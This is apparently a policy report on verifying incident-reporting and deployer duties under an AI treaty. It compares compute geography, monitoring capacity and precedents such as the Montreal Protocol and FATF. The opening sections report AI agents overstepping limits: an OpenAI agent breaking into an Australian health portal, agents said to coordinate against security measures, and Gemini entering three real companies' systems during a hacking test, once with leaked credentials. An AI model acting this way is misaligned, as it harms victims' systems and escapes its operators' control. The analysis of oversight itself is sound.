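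Australia has a signals intelligence agency, an AI Safety Institute and a national cyber security coordinator, and Services Australia runs a security centre around the clock. None of them is known to have noticed the break-in before OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look at why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

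This is only one case, and the attack was not easy to detect. The agent did not shut anything down or demand a ransom, and requests for data were normal on a portal that existed to give out statistics. Australia might well have noticed a more destructive attack sooner. But the case shows that a rich state with specialist agencies can depend on a foreign company to learn that an AI system has broken into one of the state's own websites. A government with fewer staff and worse logs would be unlikely to do better.

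Some of the failures after the email arrived were procedural, and money would not have fixed them. The agency checked the inbox once a day, and its staff spent several days confirming the flaw before they told the Signals Directorate. The Australian National Audit Office had already warned about the agency's procedures in 2024, when it examined how Services Australia managed cyber incidents. It found the arrangements only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*, and did not think the agency was well placed to keep its services running after a major breach.

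Public records of the case were incomplete even after it became famous. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A treaty partner checking Australia's honesty against its police statistics would have found no record of the case.

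On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is for officials to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, so other countries cannot learn from them why the monitoring failed.

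### Google and the Gemini breaches

Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during a test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities. According to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), the model guessed a password in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model had mistaken the three websites for part of the test. One of the companies shared its name with a fictional company in the exercise, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

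Irregular told the AI developers about the breaches in late July. Google confirmed them publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. That was 110 to 140 days after the event, depending on when in May it happened, and about seven weeks after Irregular's notice. Australians waited 98 days to hear about the Medicare break-in.

These figures measure when the public found out, which is not necessarily when a regulator or victim did. Google says it notified authorities and made sure the three companies knew. If it did so promptly, the people who most needed the information may have had it long before September. An outsider who saw only the public record might wrongly accuse Google of telling nobody. A verifier checking compliance with a duty to report confidentially would need access to those reports.

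According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google decided not to announce the breaches because the model had stopped by itself in each case, which Google took to mean that its safety checks had worked as intended. This would be a fair reason to treat the breaches as less serious, but it is a weaker reason not to disclose them, because the model had already entered other people's systems. If a reporting rule let companies decide which breaches to report, many cases like this would probably go unreported.

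OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breaches from Irregular's tests before Google did. After any of those disclosures, a regulator could have asked Irregular which other companies it had notified. Irregular had no obvious reason to keep one customer's breach secret after others had disclosed theirs, and the regulator could have used its records to discover, weeks before the newspaper did, that a report was missing. A contractor that works for several developers is therefore a useful source for a verifier, although developers might choose contractors more carefully if they knew this.

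### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

Journalists, security researchers, insurers and victims can also have evidence that a company or government left out of an incident report. Politis reports that journalists at the Australian broadcaster ABC examined logs that appeared to show OpenAI's agents coordinating attempts to get around security measures and find Australian health data. The logs were public, so the journalists did not need OpenAI's permission to read them. Nobody has confirmed a connection with the Medicare break-in.

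A verifier with two lists of incidents can estimate how many are on neither. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later see how many in a second catch have marks. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, outside sources find 30, and 12 incidents are on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the 30 that outsiders found, or 40 per cent. If they reported 40 per cent of all incidents, the total is

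40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so if the total is 100, as estimated, nobody reported the other 42. With numbers this small, the estimate could be off by chance alone, and the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other. This is often false for AI incidents. Australian journalists began covering the Medicare break-in after OpenAI had told the government and the government had told the public. When one list draws on another, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low.

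The same error occurs when some incidents are easier to notice than others, even if companies and outsiders don't copy each other's reports. Suppose a country has 40 conspicuous incidents and 1,000 obscure ones. Companies report 30 of the conspicuous ones and 10 of the obscure ones, while outsiders find 16 conspicuous and 14 obscure. About 12 conspicuous incidents and almost no obscure ones would probably appear on both lists. The verifier would again see 40 incidents reported by companies, 30 found by outsiders and 12 on both lists, and would estimate a total of 100 when the real total was 1,040.

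The estimate can also be too high. Outside researchers may concentrate on incidents that companies have not disclosed, which reduces the overlap between the two lists. If only six incidents were on both lists, the estimate would be 200. The overlap also shrinks when two reports describe one event so differently that the verifier fails to match them, which is a good reason to use a common form.

A third list, perhaps from insurers, would let the verifier test whether some sources tend to find the same cases. Even so, an estimate of 100 incidents would be poor grounds for accusing a government of hiding 42, because those 42 may have gone unnoticed. The estimate is more useful for deciding which countries or industries to examine, and for judging whether a rising number of reports reflects more harm or better reporting.

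### Self-assessment and outside evaluation

Public health officials have long faced the same problem with epidemics. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. A country that doesn't test for a disease may honestly have no cases to report, so the regulations also require countries to maintain the laboratories, surveillance and staff needed to detect outbreaks.

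The regulations let the WHO use sources other than official notices and ask a government to verify what they contain. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January. It got even this late reply only because local officials had published the statement. An AI treaty could give its secretariat the same right to demand that a government respond to outside reports.

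Countries must score their own capacities under the regulations every year. This is cheap and covers nearly everyone, but the officials who fill in the form may want to please their ministers or attract funding, and they may not know about weaknesses that nobody has tested. Since 2016 countries have also been able to invite a joint external evaluation, in which foreign experts review the country's scores, question its officials and visit facilities. The evaluation is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide weaknesses can decline, and the experts depend on their hosts for much of the evidence.

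Australia's experience with cyber incidents suggests why the outside visit is worthwhile. The National Audit Office notes that 82 per cent of the central government bodies it covered had assessed themselves as having an incident response plan, yet its auditors found that Services Australia's arrangements were only partly effective. These findings are compatible because the self-assessment covered whether a plan existed, while the auditors examined how the agency managed incidents. Self-reporting on AI has had problems too. *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson 2026) describes research that found many Australian agencies failing to report properly on their own compliance with AI transparency rules.

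Evaluators could test an AI reporting system more directly by sending a realistic notice to an agency's public inbox and timing how long it took to reach the national authority. In the Medicare case, the real notice took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute. Evaluators could also ask to see incidents that officials had investigated and decided not to report, which would help distinguish a country with few incidents from one that had not looked for them.

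A state could pass every test and still withhold a report about an attack by its own intelligence service. The verifier would then have to rely on the victim, the AI company or someone inside the service to reveal the attack.

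## Which states would hold these duties, and what they can monitor

A government that covers up an attack by its own hackers breaks a reporting duty deliberately. Many governments would break it without knowing, because nobody would tell them about the incident. If a role-based scheme gave such duties mainly to these governments, it would ask the most of the states with the least means to comply. The argument that it would do so has three premises:

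- Duties to prevent misuse, control access and report incidents are harder to verify than limits on training.
- A role-based scheme would assign these duties to deployer states.
- Deployer states have the least monitoring capacity.

No published proposal appears to contain the whole argument. Harack and colleagues compare how hard different rules are to verify, and Hacker and colleagues divide countries into developer and deployer states, but neither connects the two ideas.

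### Whether the duties are harder to verify

A duty to ensure that nobody misuses a model is harder to verify than a limit on training, and so is any duty that covers open-weight models on private machines. But a duty to run a filter in a known data centre may well be easier to verify than a training cap as low as 10^24 FLOP.

The argument therefore depends on "deployer duties" meaning mainly duties of result and duties that cover hardware outside known data centres. A treaty that only required companies to run filters would support the argument much less.

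### Whether deployer states would hold them

Existing proposals divide the work differently. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to companies rather than countries, and gives developers the heavier ones. MIRI would apply its training limits to every member, and expects founding members such as the United States and China to do much of the monitoring early on, when it costs the most. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, recommends phasing in obligations for countries with little capacity.

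The United States and China also use AI on a vast scale. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* (Dias, 2026), a study for the non-profit Partnership on AI, ranks the United States first in ChatGPT use, followed by India with 16 per cent of visitors and Brazil with 5.8 per cent. If duties applied wherever AI is used, the United States would have more ChatGPT users to monitor than any other country. It could avoid deployer duties only if the treaty exempted it, and other members would have little reason to agree to that. Unlike the United States, most countries would have only deployer duties in practice, since nobody there trains frontier models.

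Which state has the duty to prevent misuse depends on how the treaty is worded. Suppose someone in Nairobi plans a cyberattack using a Californian company's chatbot, which runs in an Irish data centre. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) point out that the country hosting a data centre, the operator's home country and the users' country may all claim jurisdiction over it. If the treaty assigns the duty to the user's country, Kenya has to stop something that only the company can see. If it assigns the duty to the company's home country, the United States is responsible, and the mismatch between who has the duty and who can monitor largely disappears for this kind of misuse.

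### Three abilities that "monitoring capacity" can mean

A state with good monitoring capacity might be able to do any of these:

- make local firms comply, which takes inspectors, courts and the power to impose penalties;
- prove its compliance to other governments, which takes records that foreigners can examine and have reason to trust;
- check whether other states comply, which takes intelligence services, technical experts or a share in an international inspectorate.

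Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* similarly separates a state's capacity to carry out its own AI laws from its control over the data and computing that cross its borders. A government can be good at one and bad at the other. A strict regulator might regularly fine careless firms and still have no evidence to give its treaty partners beyond its own assurances. A country with very few officials might easily convince its partners if all its AI ran in one data centre that foreign inspectors could enter.

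A poor country could also prove its compliance with training limits more easily than with deployer duties. A country with almost no AI chips cannot host a frontier training run, and records of chip sales would help it prove this. It has no comparable way to prove that none of its people used a foreign chatbot to commit a crime, because using one requires only a phone and an internet connection.

The same country could do very little to check whether the United States and China were respecting a training limit. MIRI acknowledges that small states may hesitate to join its proposed treaty because they have less intelligence infrastructure and because monitoring countries outside the treaty would be expensive relative to the size of their economies. Low capacity is therefore a problem under a training limit too. But a poor country could leave most of that monitoring to others, whereas nobody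 else is obviously responsible for monitoring how its own people use AI.

### Where the evidence is

A deployer state may be unable to monitor a duty even with excellent staff, because a company in another country has the records.

| Duty | Where the evidence lies | Who can reach it | What a deployer state must request from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep training below a limit | Chips, power use and logs at data centres | The host state; the operator's home state, through the operator | Chip sales records; any logs that a foreign operator keeps elsewhere |
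| Prevent misuse of a foreign chatbot | The provider's conversations, alerts and filter logs | The provider and its home state | Conversations, account details and warnings about local users |
| Prevent misuse of a local service built on a foreign model | The local firm's settings and customer records; the provider's alerts | The deployer state for the firm; the provider's home state for the alerts | Filter versions and abuse alerts |
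| Prevent misuse of an open-weight model | The user's machine, or a company that hosts the model | The state where the machine is, if it can find it | Records from any foreign host |
| Control access | Applications, approvals and customer lists | The provider's home state; the deployer state for local resellers | The names of local customers with access, and the reasons for approving them |
| Report incidents | Victims' systems and the AI company's logs | The deployer state for victims; the company's home state for its logs | Notice of the incident, and logs that show what the model did |

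Dias notes that an American law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, stops companies from giving foreign authorities people's personal communications, even in anonymised form, unless the foreign country has a suitable agreement with the United States. One kind is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to obtain evidence for it. Such requests may work for a criminal case, but they are a poor way to monitor a service, because they can take months and companies may delete their abuse logs after 30 days. As Dias describes it, the ban covers the content of communications, so a company could presumably still tell a foreign regulator which filters it runs and how many local accounts it has suspended.

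The United States can get data stored abroad more easily than other countries can get data stored in the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can issue warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024, *Compute North vs. Compute South*). If an American company stored chat logs in Brazil, the United States could demand them from the company, but Brazil would have to ask for logs that the same company stored in Virginia.

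A country's own laws can also make monitoring harder. Dias describes a Kenyan research organisation, AICE Africa, that wanted to assess the safety of AI systems while complying with data protection laws in Kenya and neighbouring countries. It used federated learning, which trains a model on data that never leaves people's devices, and blockchain cryptography, both of which are expensive and difficult to set up. Dias thinks simple anonymisation could have protected people just as well for much less money.

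### Where the chips are

If a model runs in a data centre on a state's territory, that state can at least send inspectors there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map where states have this opportunity with public cloud companies, which rent computing to anyone who pays. In October 2023 they used the websites and customer interfaces of three American and three Chinese companies to record which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each cloud region, a group of connected data centres near one city. They also interviewed ten experts.

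Countries fell into three groups based on the AI chips available in their public clouds. "Compute North" countries had the A100 or H100, the chips most useful for training large models. "Compute South" countries had only the V100, a chip from 2017 that is better suited to running models than to training them. "Compute Desert" countries had none of these chips.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, repeated the census with nine companies that have about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the main results:

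| | October 2023 | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with chips suited to training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips suited only to inference | 13 | 9 |

More than 150 countries had no AI chips in either count. In the update, Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Argentina, Chile and Peru were on the first list but not in the update. Cloud companies may have retired their old chips there, or the researchers may have changed what they counted, so the table is not a reliable guide to change over time.

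Counting regions also hides differences in size, since a region with a handful of chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions with AI chips, or 20 per cent, but Dias cites an estimate that it has 75 per cent of the world's clusters of GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. The first census also left out Google's own chips, private data centres and government supercomputers.

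The Compute Desert is a poor proxy for weak states. In 2023 it included Norway, Finland, Belgium and the United Arab Emirates. Finland hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 GPUs, which the census did not cover. Norway requires data centre operators to register and provide basic details of their capabilities and workloads, so its government may know more about its data centres than those of many countries with far more AI chips. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* counts 13 OECD members with training chips in the same census and four with chips suited only to inference. The OECD has 38 members, most of them rich, so more than half had neither in the census.

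The census is better evidence of who can inspect hardware than of where people use AI. Interviewees told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that companies run inference close to users when delays would spoil the service, as with voice assistants. People typing to a chatbot will tolerate a short delay, so the model can run on another continent. A chip from 2017 may also struggle to run the largest current models. Even Compute South countries may therefore rely on data centres abroad for their most capable AI services, which are presumably the ones that matter most for a treaty.

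### Who runs the data centres

A government does not necessarily have access to the records of a data centre on its territory. Richardson and colleagues compiled public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects by number and 48 per cent by value. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, their share was 27 per cent by number and 56 per cent by value. Domestic operators accounted for only 11 per cent of total value.

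These are rough estimates. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in 2024, and could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 per cent of the total. They also warn that their estimate of the Chinese share, 5 per cent by value, is probably too low. The Oxford researchers' update is consistent with these estimates. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 cloud regions with AI chips, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Since only 26 of these regions were in the United States, American companies must have run at least 61 abroad.

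Richardson and colleagues see this as an opportunity for the US government, which could have the operators keep records and enforce AI rules in other countries. That might help verify a training limit, because one government could obtain records from a large part of the world's data centres. It is less attractive to a host country that has to rely on a foreign company, answerable to a foreign government, for evidence of its own compliance.

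A country can buy more control from American technology companies, which now sell "sovereign" products that let customers run models on local infrastructure. But Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products often change how a country depends on foreign suppliers rather than ending that dependence. Such a product would still help with monitoring if it gave local inspectors access to the logs.

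### Money, skills and a seat at the table

Dias interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. They worked in civil society, universities and assurance firms, which check whether AI systems are trustworthy. They described shortages of time, computing, training and money. One said that certification bodies in many developing countries lacked the staff and funding to take on AI. Dias also found that skilled people often leave for better-paid jobs in richer countries.

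India initially allocated about $2 million to trust and safety and Brazil about $7 million, compared with $65 million for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025 and $36.5 million for Canada's. On these figures, Britain spends more than 30 times as much as India, which has about 20 times as many people. The categories may not match, and even figures for one institute can vary, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap. Hacker and colleagues, for example, put the British institute's funding at €116 million in 2024, perhaps because they counted a longer period.

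For most governments, finding people who can design AI tests and interpret the answers is probably harder than paying for computing. Dias gives the example of HELM, a Stanford project that tested 30 language models in 42 scenarios. It spent $38,001 on access to the commercial models and needed about 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones. The commercial fees would have taken less than 2 per cent of India's $2 million. These costs are high for a university department, however, and Duke University researchers reasonably warn that institutions without affordable computing cannot audit AI.

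Some of the people a verifier needs live only in deployer states. A standard test for bias in language models covers race, religion and gender but leaves out caste, so Indian researchers had to rewrite its questions and translate them into seven languages. Similarly, a tester in London who speaks only English could miss a filter that fails in Hausa or Tamil. A Nigerian or Indian institute with a small budget might therefore find weaknesses that Britain's much larger institute would not.

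Poorer countries also have little say in international discussions about AI. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development agency, cites a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives, including the Council of Europe's convention and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. In that count, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of the seven. Dias adds that Kenya is the only developing country in the international network of AI safety institutes, although India and China have similar bodies.

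Participation is an indirect measure of monitoring capacity, since a country can sign a declaration without training any inspectors. It may still affect whom a regulator can contact when something goes wrong, and whether anyone designs shared tests with the regulator's country in mind. UNCTAD also notes that technology companies have less reason to build relationships with small countries than with large markets. A company that ignored questions from a Pacific island state would lose little business.

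A small country might be reluctant to demand evidence even if its laws allowed it. Dias points out that the EU's AI Act drew a strong diplomatic reaction, including tariff threats, because it binds foreign companies. A government that depends on foreign aid would find such threats much harder to resist than the EU does.

### Deployer states are not all alike

Cai and Guan sort the countries of the Global South by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. They assess capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. This gives four types:

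- "Development-first" states, including most members of the African Union, mainly want AI to help their economies grow.
- "Rule-balancing" states, represented by the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, adapt outside rules on safety and compliance.
- "Sovereignty-shaping" states, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, want technology and rules of their own.
- "External-embedding" states, such as those of the Pacific and the Caribbean, rely on regional organisations and borrowed templates.

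The types are useful for showing that deployer states differ in capacity, but they are too broad for a treaty secretariat to determine what each state can monitor. ASEAN, for example, includes both Singapore, which had five cloud regions with AI chips in the 2023 census, and Laos, which had no cloud regions.

Cai and Guan also use some crude indicators. They count about 260 data centres in Africa and 369 in China, but this does not mean that Africa has anything like 70 per cent of China's computing power. The counts also do not show how many officials are able to inspect a data centre.

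### The case for enforcement by deployer states

Hacker and colleagues argue that deployer states have more power than the mismatch argument suggests. A small country usually cannot reach a foreign developer's staff or assets, but it can reach a local firm that builds a service on the developer's model. It can fine the firm, take it to court or close it without help from abroad. These powers could cover a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis, a bank with an AI adviser, or a start-up that sells a chatbot.

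Hacker and colleagues also expect firms that adapt AI models to be easier to regulate than large technology platforms. Adapting a model is similar to ordinary software development, so the market for AI services should contain many firms, none powerful enough to dictate lenient enforcement. A firm that obeys the rules has reason to complain about competitors that save money by ignoring them. Hacker and colleagues think the regulator would also have a better chance of hiring people who understand the technology, because it would not be bidding against a few very rich companies.

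A state may need very little from a foreign AI developer to monitor some duties of the local firms that use its models. Businesses that use a model through Google's cloud own the logs, for instance, so a local regulator could demand them. The regulator could also order local firms to keep logs, identify customers and report incidents.

Market concentration can give a company power over a regulator, but it also makes the company easier to monitor. Suppose a country has 5,000 small firms that offer AI services and ten inspectors who can each audit 20 firms a year. The inspectors would audit each firm once every 25 years on average. If all 5,000 firms used the same provider's filter, the inspectors could learn far more from a single visit to that provider.

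Complaints from competitors would only partly make up for this. A rival will notice if a firm sells a service without a required licence, but it cannot see whether the firm deletes its logs or ignores signs of abuse. Many people also use foreign chatbots directly, with no local firm involved. Their country could block the service or threaten to, but a threat from India would be more credible than one from Fiji, because India accounts for 16 per cent of ChatGPT's visitors.

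Hacker and colleagues accept much of this. Their case depends on competitive markets, capable courts and properly funded regulators, which many deployer states lack. They also concede that only a few "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules against developers abroad. They suggest that other countries form coalitions to influence international technical standards, since standards bodies usually give each national body one vote. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* is more sceptical of rules that aren't backed by any computing capacity, and warns that whoever controls the models and chips may disregard such rules when they matter most.

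The argument for local enforcement is strongest on whether a state can make its own firms comply, but it doesn't explain how the state would prove their compliance to anyone else. A regulator's annual report might satisfy friendly governments, but a rival would want to examine the cases behind it. Officials who can barely keep up with local firms would have to prepare that evidence too.

### Where the mismatch fits

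The mismatch is most serious for poor states with small markets, few specialists and little influence over foreign companies, including many members of the African Union and the island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean. If a treaty made them responsible for preventing all misuse by people on their territory, they would have to answer for conversations they cannot read. Incident reporting would be somewhat easier because they could examine the victims' computers, but victims often can't tell that an AI system was involved.

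The same states could comply much more easily with a few duties of conduct. They could license local firms that offer AI services, require those firms to keep records, and name an office to receive reports. Most of these states would have to do even less under a high training limit, because they have too few chips to exceed it.

India and Brazil fit the argument only partly. Their enormous numbers of users give them a great deal to monitor, and their safety budgets are small. But they have courts, universities and technical specialists, and their large markets give foreign companies commercial reasons to answer their questions. They could probably get much better evidence if they chose to spend more on it.

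Rich deployer states such as Australia, Canada and Norway are limited less by money than by access to foreign companies' records. After the Medicare break-in, a larger Australian institute might have responded faster, but it could not have read OpenAI's logs without OpenAI's cooperation. These states can supervise local firms reasonably well but depend on other countries for much of the other supervision.

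The United States and China would have the most monitoring capacity and the most duties, since they would be subject to training limits as well. They can compel their own companies to hand over records, which gives them an advantage in verifying access controls and safeguards on hosted models. That advantage mostly disappears with open-weight models because there is no provider to ask, though a wealthy state still has more investigators to follow up a crime than a poor one does.

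## How other treaties handled members with little monitoring capacity

States with small civil services have taken on monitoring duties before. Nearly every country has agreed, or been required, to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, account for nuclear material, keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and stop money laundering. These duties have different legal bases. The Montreal Protocol is a treaty, and small quantities protocols are additions to the agreements that states sign under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works without a treaty, through standards on money laundering that governments agree to meet.

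| | Montreal Protocol | FATF | Resolution 1540 | Small quantities protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each member must do | Phase out listed chemicals, license trade in them, report yearly figures | Pass and enforce laws against money laundering and terrorist finance | Pass and enforce laws that keep weapons and their ingredients from terrorists | Declare nuclear material, announce plans for a nuclear facility, admit inspectors |
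| Who checks | A secretariat and a committee of members | Experts from other countries | A Security Council committee, from documents | International inspectors |
| Independent evidence | Trading partners' figures, measurements of the air | Case files and interviews during a visit | Published laws and other official information | Inspections, satellite images, trade records |
| Help for poor members | Later deadlines, money for equipment and staff | Advice and training | Advice on request | Fewer procedures, training |
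| What follows a failure | Usually a plan and more help; loss of trade rights is possible | Public listing, after which foreign banks may withdraw | No set penalty | No clean bill of health; serious breaches can go to the Security Council |

### Ozone reports and the offices that write them

The Montreal Protocol relies heavily on what governments report. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 7* requires each country to send the secretariat figures on its production, imports and exports of every listed chemical. The figures are due within nine months of the end of the year.

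The protocol calculates many of its cuts from what a country produced and consumed in certain base years. A country without real data for those years may send its best estimate. This helps governments with poor records but also gives them a reason to guess high, because a larger starting figure allows more production and consumption later. A country that wants to change its figure must therefore justify the change to the protocol's Implementation Committee, according to UNEP, and the members as a whole must approve it.

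The Montreal Protocol also gives developing countries more time. Rich countries had to stop making most CFCs, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The protocol now covers HFCs too, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. Cuts in HFCs are measured against base years of 2011 to 2013 for rich countries, 2020 to 2022 for most developing countries and 2024 to 2026 for the rest.

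The Montreal Protocol requires members to license imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. Most developing countries make none of these chemicals, so port officials can control most of the supply. Licences also produce two records of each shipment. If one country reports selling 100 tonnes to another that reports buying only 60, the secretariat can ask both about the missing 40.

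Under the Montreal Protocol, rich members pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers much of what it costs developing countries to replace the chemicals the treaty controls. The fund also helps pay for national ozone offices in most of those countries. An office may have only a few staff, but they can issue licences, collect importers' figures and write the annual report. Without the office, this work would fall to an environment ministry that might have no staff to spare.

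### How air samples exposed unreported CFC-11

Reports and licences might not reveal a factory that secretly made a banned chemical and sold it within the country. Something like this happened with CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam was still leaking the gas, but scientists expected emissions to decline as less of it remained in the foam.

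Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead. They used air samples from remote stations to track the gas's concentration, which changes in a simple way:

yearly change = emissions − concentration / lifetime.

CFC-11 has an average lifetime in the atmosphere of about 57.5 years. Between 2002 and 2012 its concentration averaged roughly 247 parts per trillion, so about 4.3 parts per trillion broke down each year. The stations recorded a fall of only 2.1 a year, so new emissions were adding about 2.2. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs around 24,000 tonnes, which puts emissions at about 53,000 tonnes a year, close to the 54,000 from Montzka and colleagues' fuller model.

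After 2012 the concentration fell only about half as fast as before. The model estimated that emissions averaged 67,000 tonnes a year from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000.

Two other measurements supported the same conclusion. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 per cent, as it would if emissions in the north had risen. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities. They had not done so before 2013.

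Montzka and colleagues considered innocent explanations. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but their simulations could not reproduce the growing difference between the hemispheres without extra emissions. For old foam to explain the increase, it would have had to leak at twice its earlier rate, which they thought improbable. They concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

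The measurements had limits as evidence against a particular country. They pointed to a region rather than a factory, and the paper came out more than five years after emissions began to rise. Data from stations in South Korea and Japan later showed that a large part of the increase came from eastern China. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Despite their limits, the measurements revealed a violation that the official figures had missed, and they did not depend on the monitoring capacity of the country responsible.

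### Whether AI misuse leaves a comparable signal

CFC-11 from any factory spreads through the atmosphere, so a station in Hawaii can detect emissions from Asia without anyone's permission. A harmful chatbot conversation, however, leaves records only on the computers involved, and Harack and colleagues warn that other states cannot reliably see what those computers do.

Scientists also knew what CFC-11 levels to expect if everyone complied. Permitted production was close to zero and old foam leaked at a roughly known rate, so a large excess was suspicious. By contrast, nearly all AI use is legal, and nobody knows how much misuse would remain in a country that enforced every rule.

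For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent may be decoy computers that researchers connect to the internet for hackers to find. A worldwide network of decoys could record attacks without any government's consent, and a sudden rise in attacks might be a useful warning. But attackers often send their traffic through other countries, and it would usually be hard to tell from the decoys' records whether an attacker had used AI. Decoys also would not detect someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon.

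Training is somewhat easier to detect from outside than deployers' compliance, through signs such as a large data centre's cooling and power use. As with the air measurements, a poor country does not have to collect this data itself.

### Peer evaluation of money-laundering controls

Money laundering resembles AI misuse more closely than CFC production does. A transfer of stolen money can look like an ordinary payment, private companies hold the records, the people responsible may be in another country, and outsiders cannot measure the total amount laundered.

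The G7 countries created FATF with the European Commission and eight other governments to set common standards. Teams of experts from other countries evaluate each government in turn. They compare its laws with 40 recommendations and separately rate how well its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as investigating and prosecuting money launderers. The experts read documents and then visit the country to question officials and companies, much as foreign health experts do under the International Health Regulations.

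The two ratings can differ widely. A parliament can copy a good law from another country in a few months, but prosecutors may take years to learn how to use it. When FATF placed Kenya under increased monitoring, it criticized the country partly for failing to prosecute cases effectively, according to Mwanaspoti's *What Kenya stands to lose*. The round of evaluations FATF began in late 2025 puts more emphasis on effectiveness, so it will probably be harder for countries with few investigators.

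Countries with serious weaknesses that agree to fix them go on a "grey list". Those that do too little and refuse to cooperate go on a "black list". Grey-listing carries no official sanctions, but foreign banks may stop handling payments to a listed country to avoid the extra checks and possible trouble with their own regulators.

### What grey-listing costs a country

The cost of being listed is hard to estimate because FATF lists countries with weak controls, which investors might avoid anyway. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) uses two methods to separate the effect of listing from the effect of weak controls. The first compares money flows around the time of listing with the flows that economic conditions would have predicted. The second looks for a sudden change when FATF published its decision, since a country's economy and institutions rarely change overnight.

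Banking and capital inflows fell by an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP after FATF listed a country. A second method gave an immediate drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with a yearly GDP of $20 billion, the first range means a fall of $65 million to $130 million a quarter. The fall occurred mainly in emerging and developing economies. Only 40 to 70 per cent of it reversed after FATF took a country off the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

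Other estimates vary widely. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, found a much larger effect, which Mwanaspoti gives as an average fall in capital flows of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Lagarda and Verastegui also review work that found little or no consistent effect, including a study of 126 countries that used annual data. They think annual figures are too coarse to show a sudden change. Monthly records of bank messages support this view, because they show 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments to listed countries. Listing therefore probably reduces payments into a country, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

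Lagarda and Verastegui do not claim to show whether the pressure reduces crime. U4 Helpdesk's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* (2023), a review focused on sub-Saharan Africa, found that listing had driven successful reforms because governments commit to a plan for fixing particular weaknesses. Another study in Lagarda and Verastegui's review argues that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Both could be true, since a government under pressure will probably start with the changes evaluators can see most easily.

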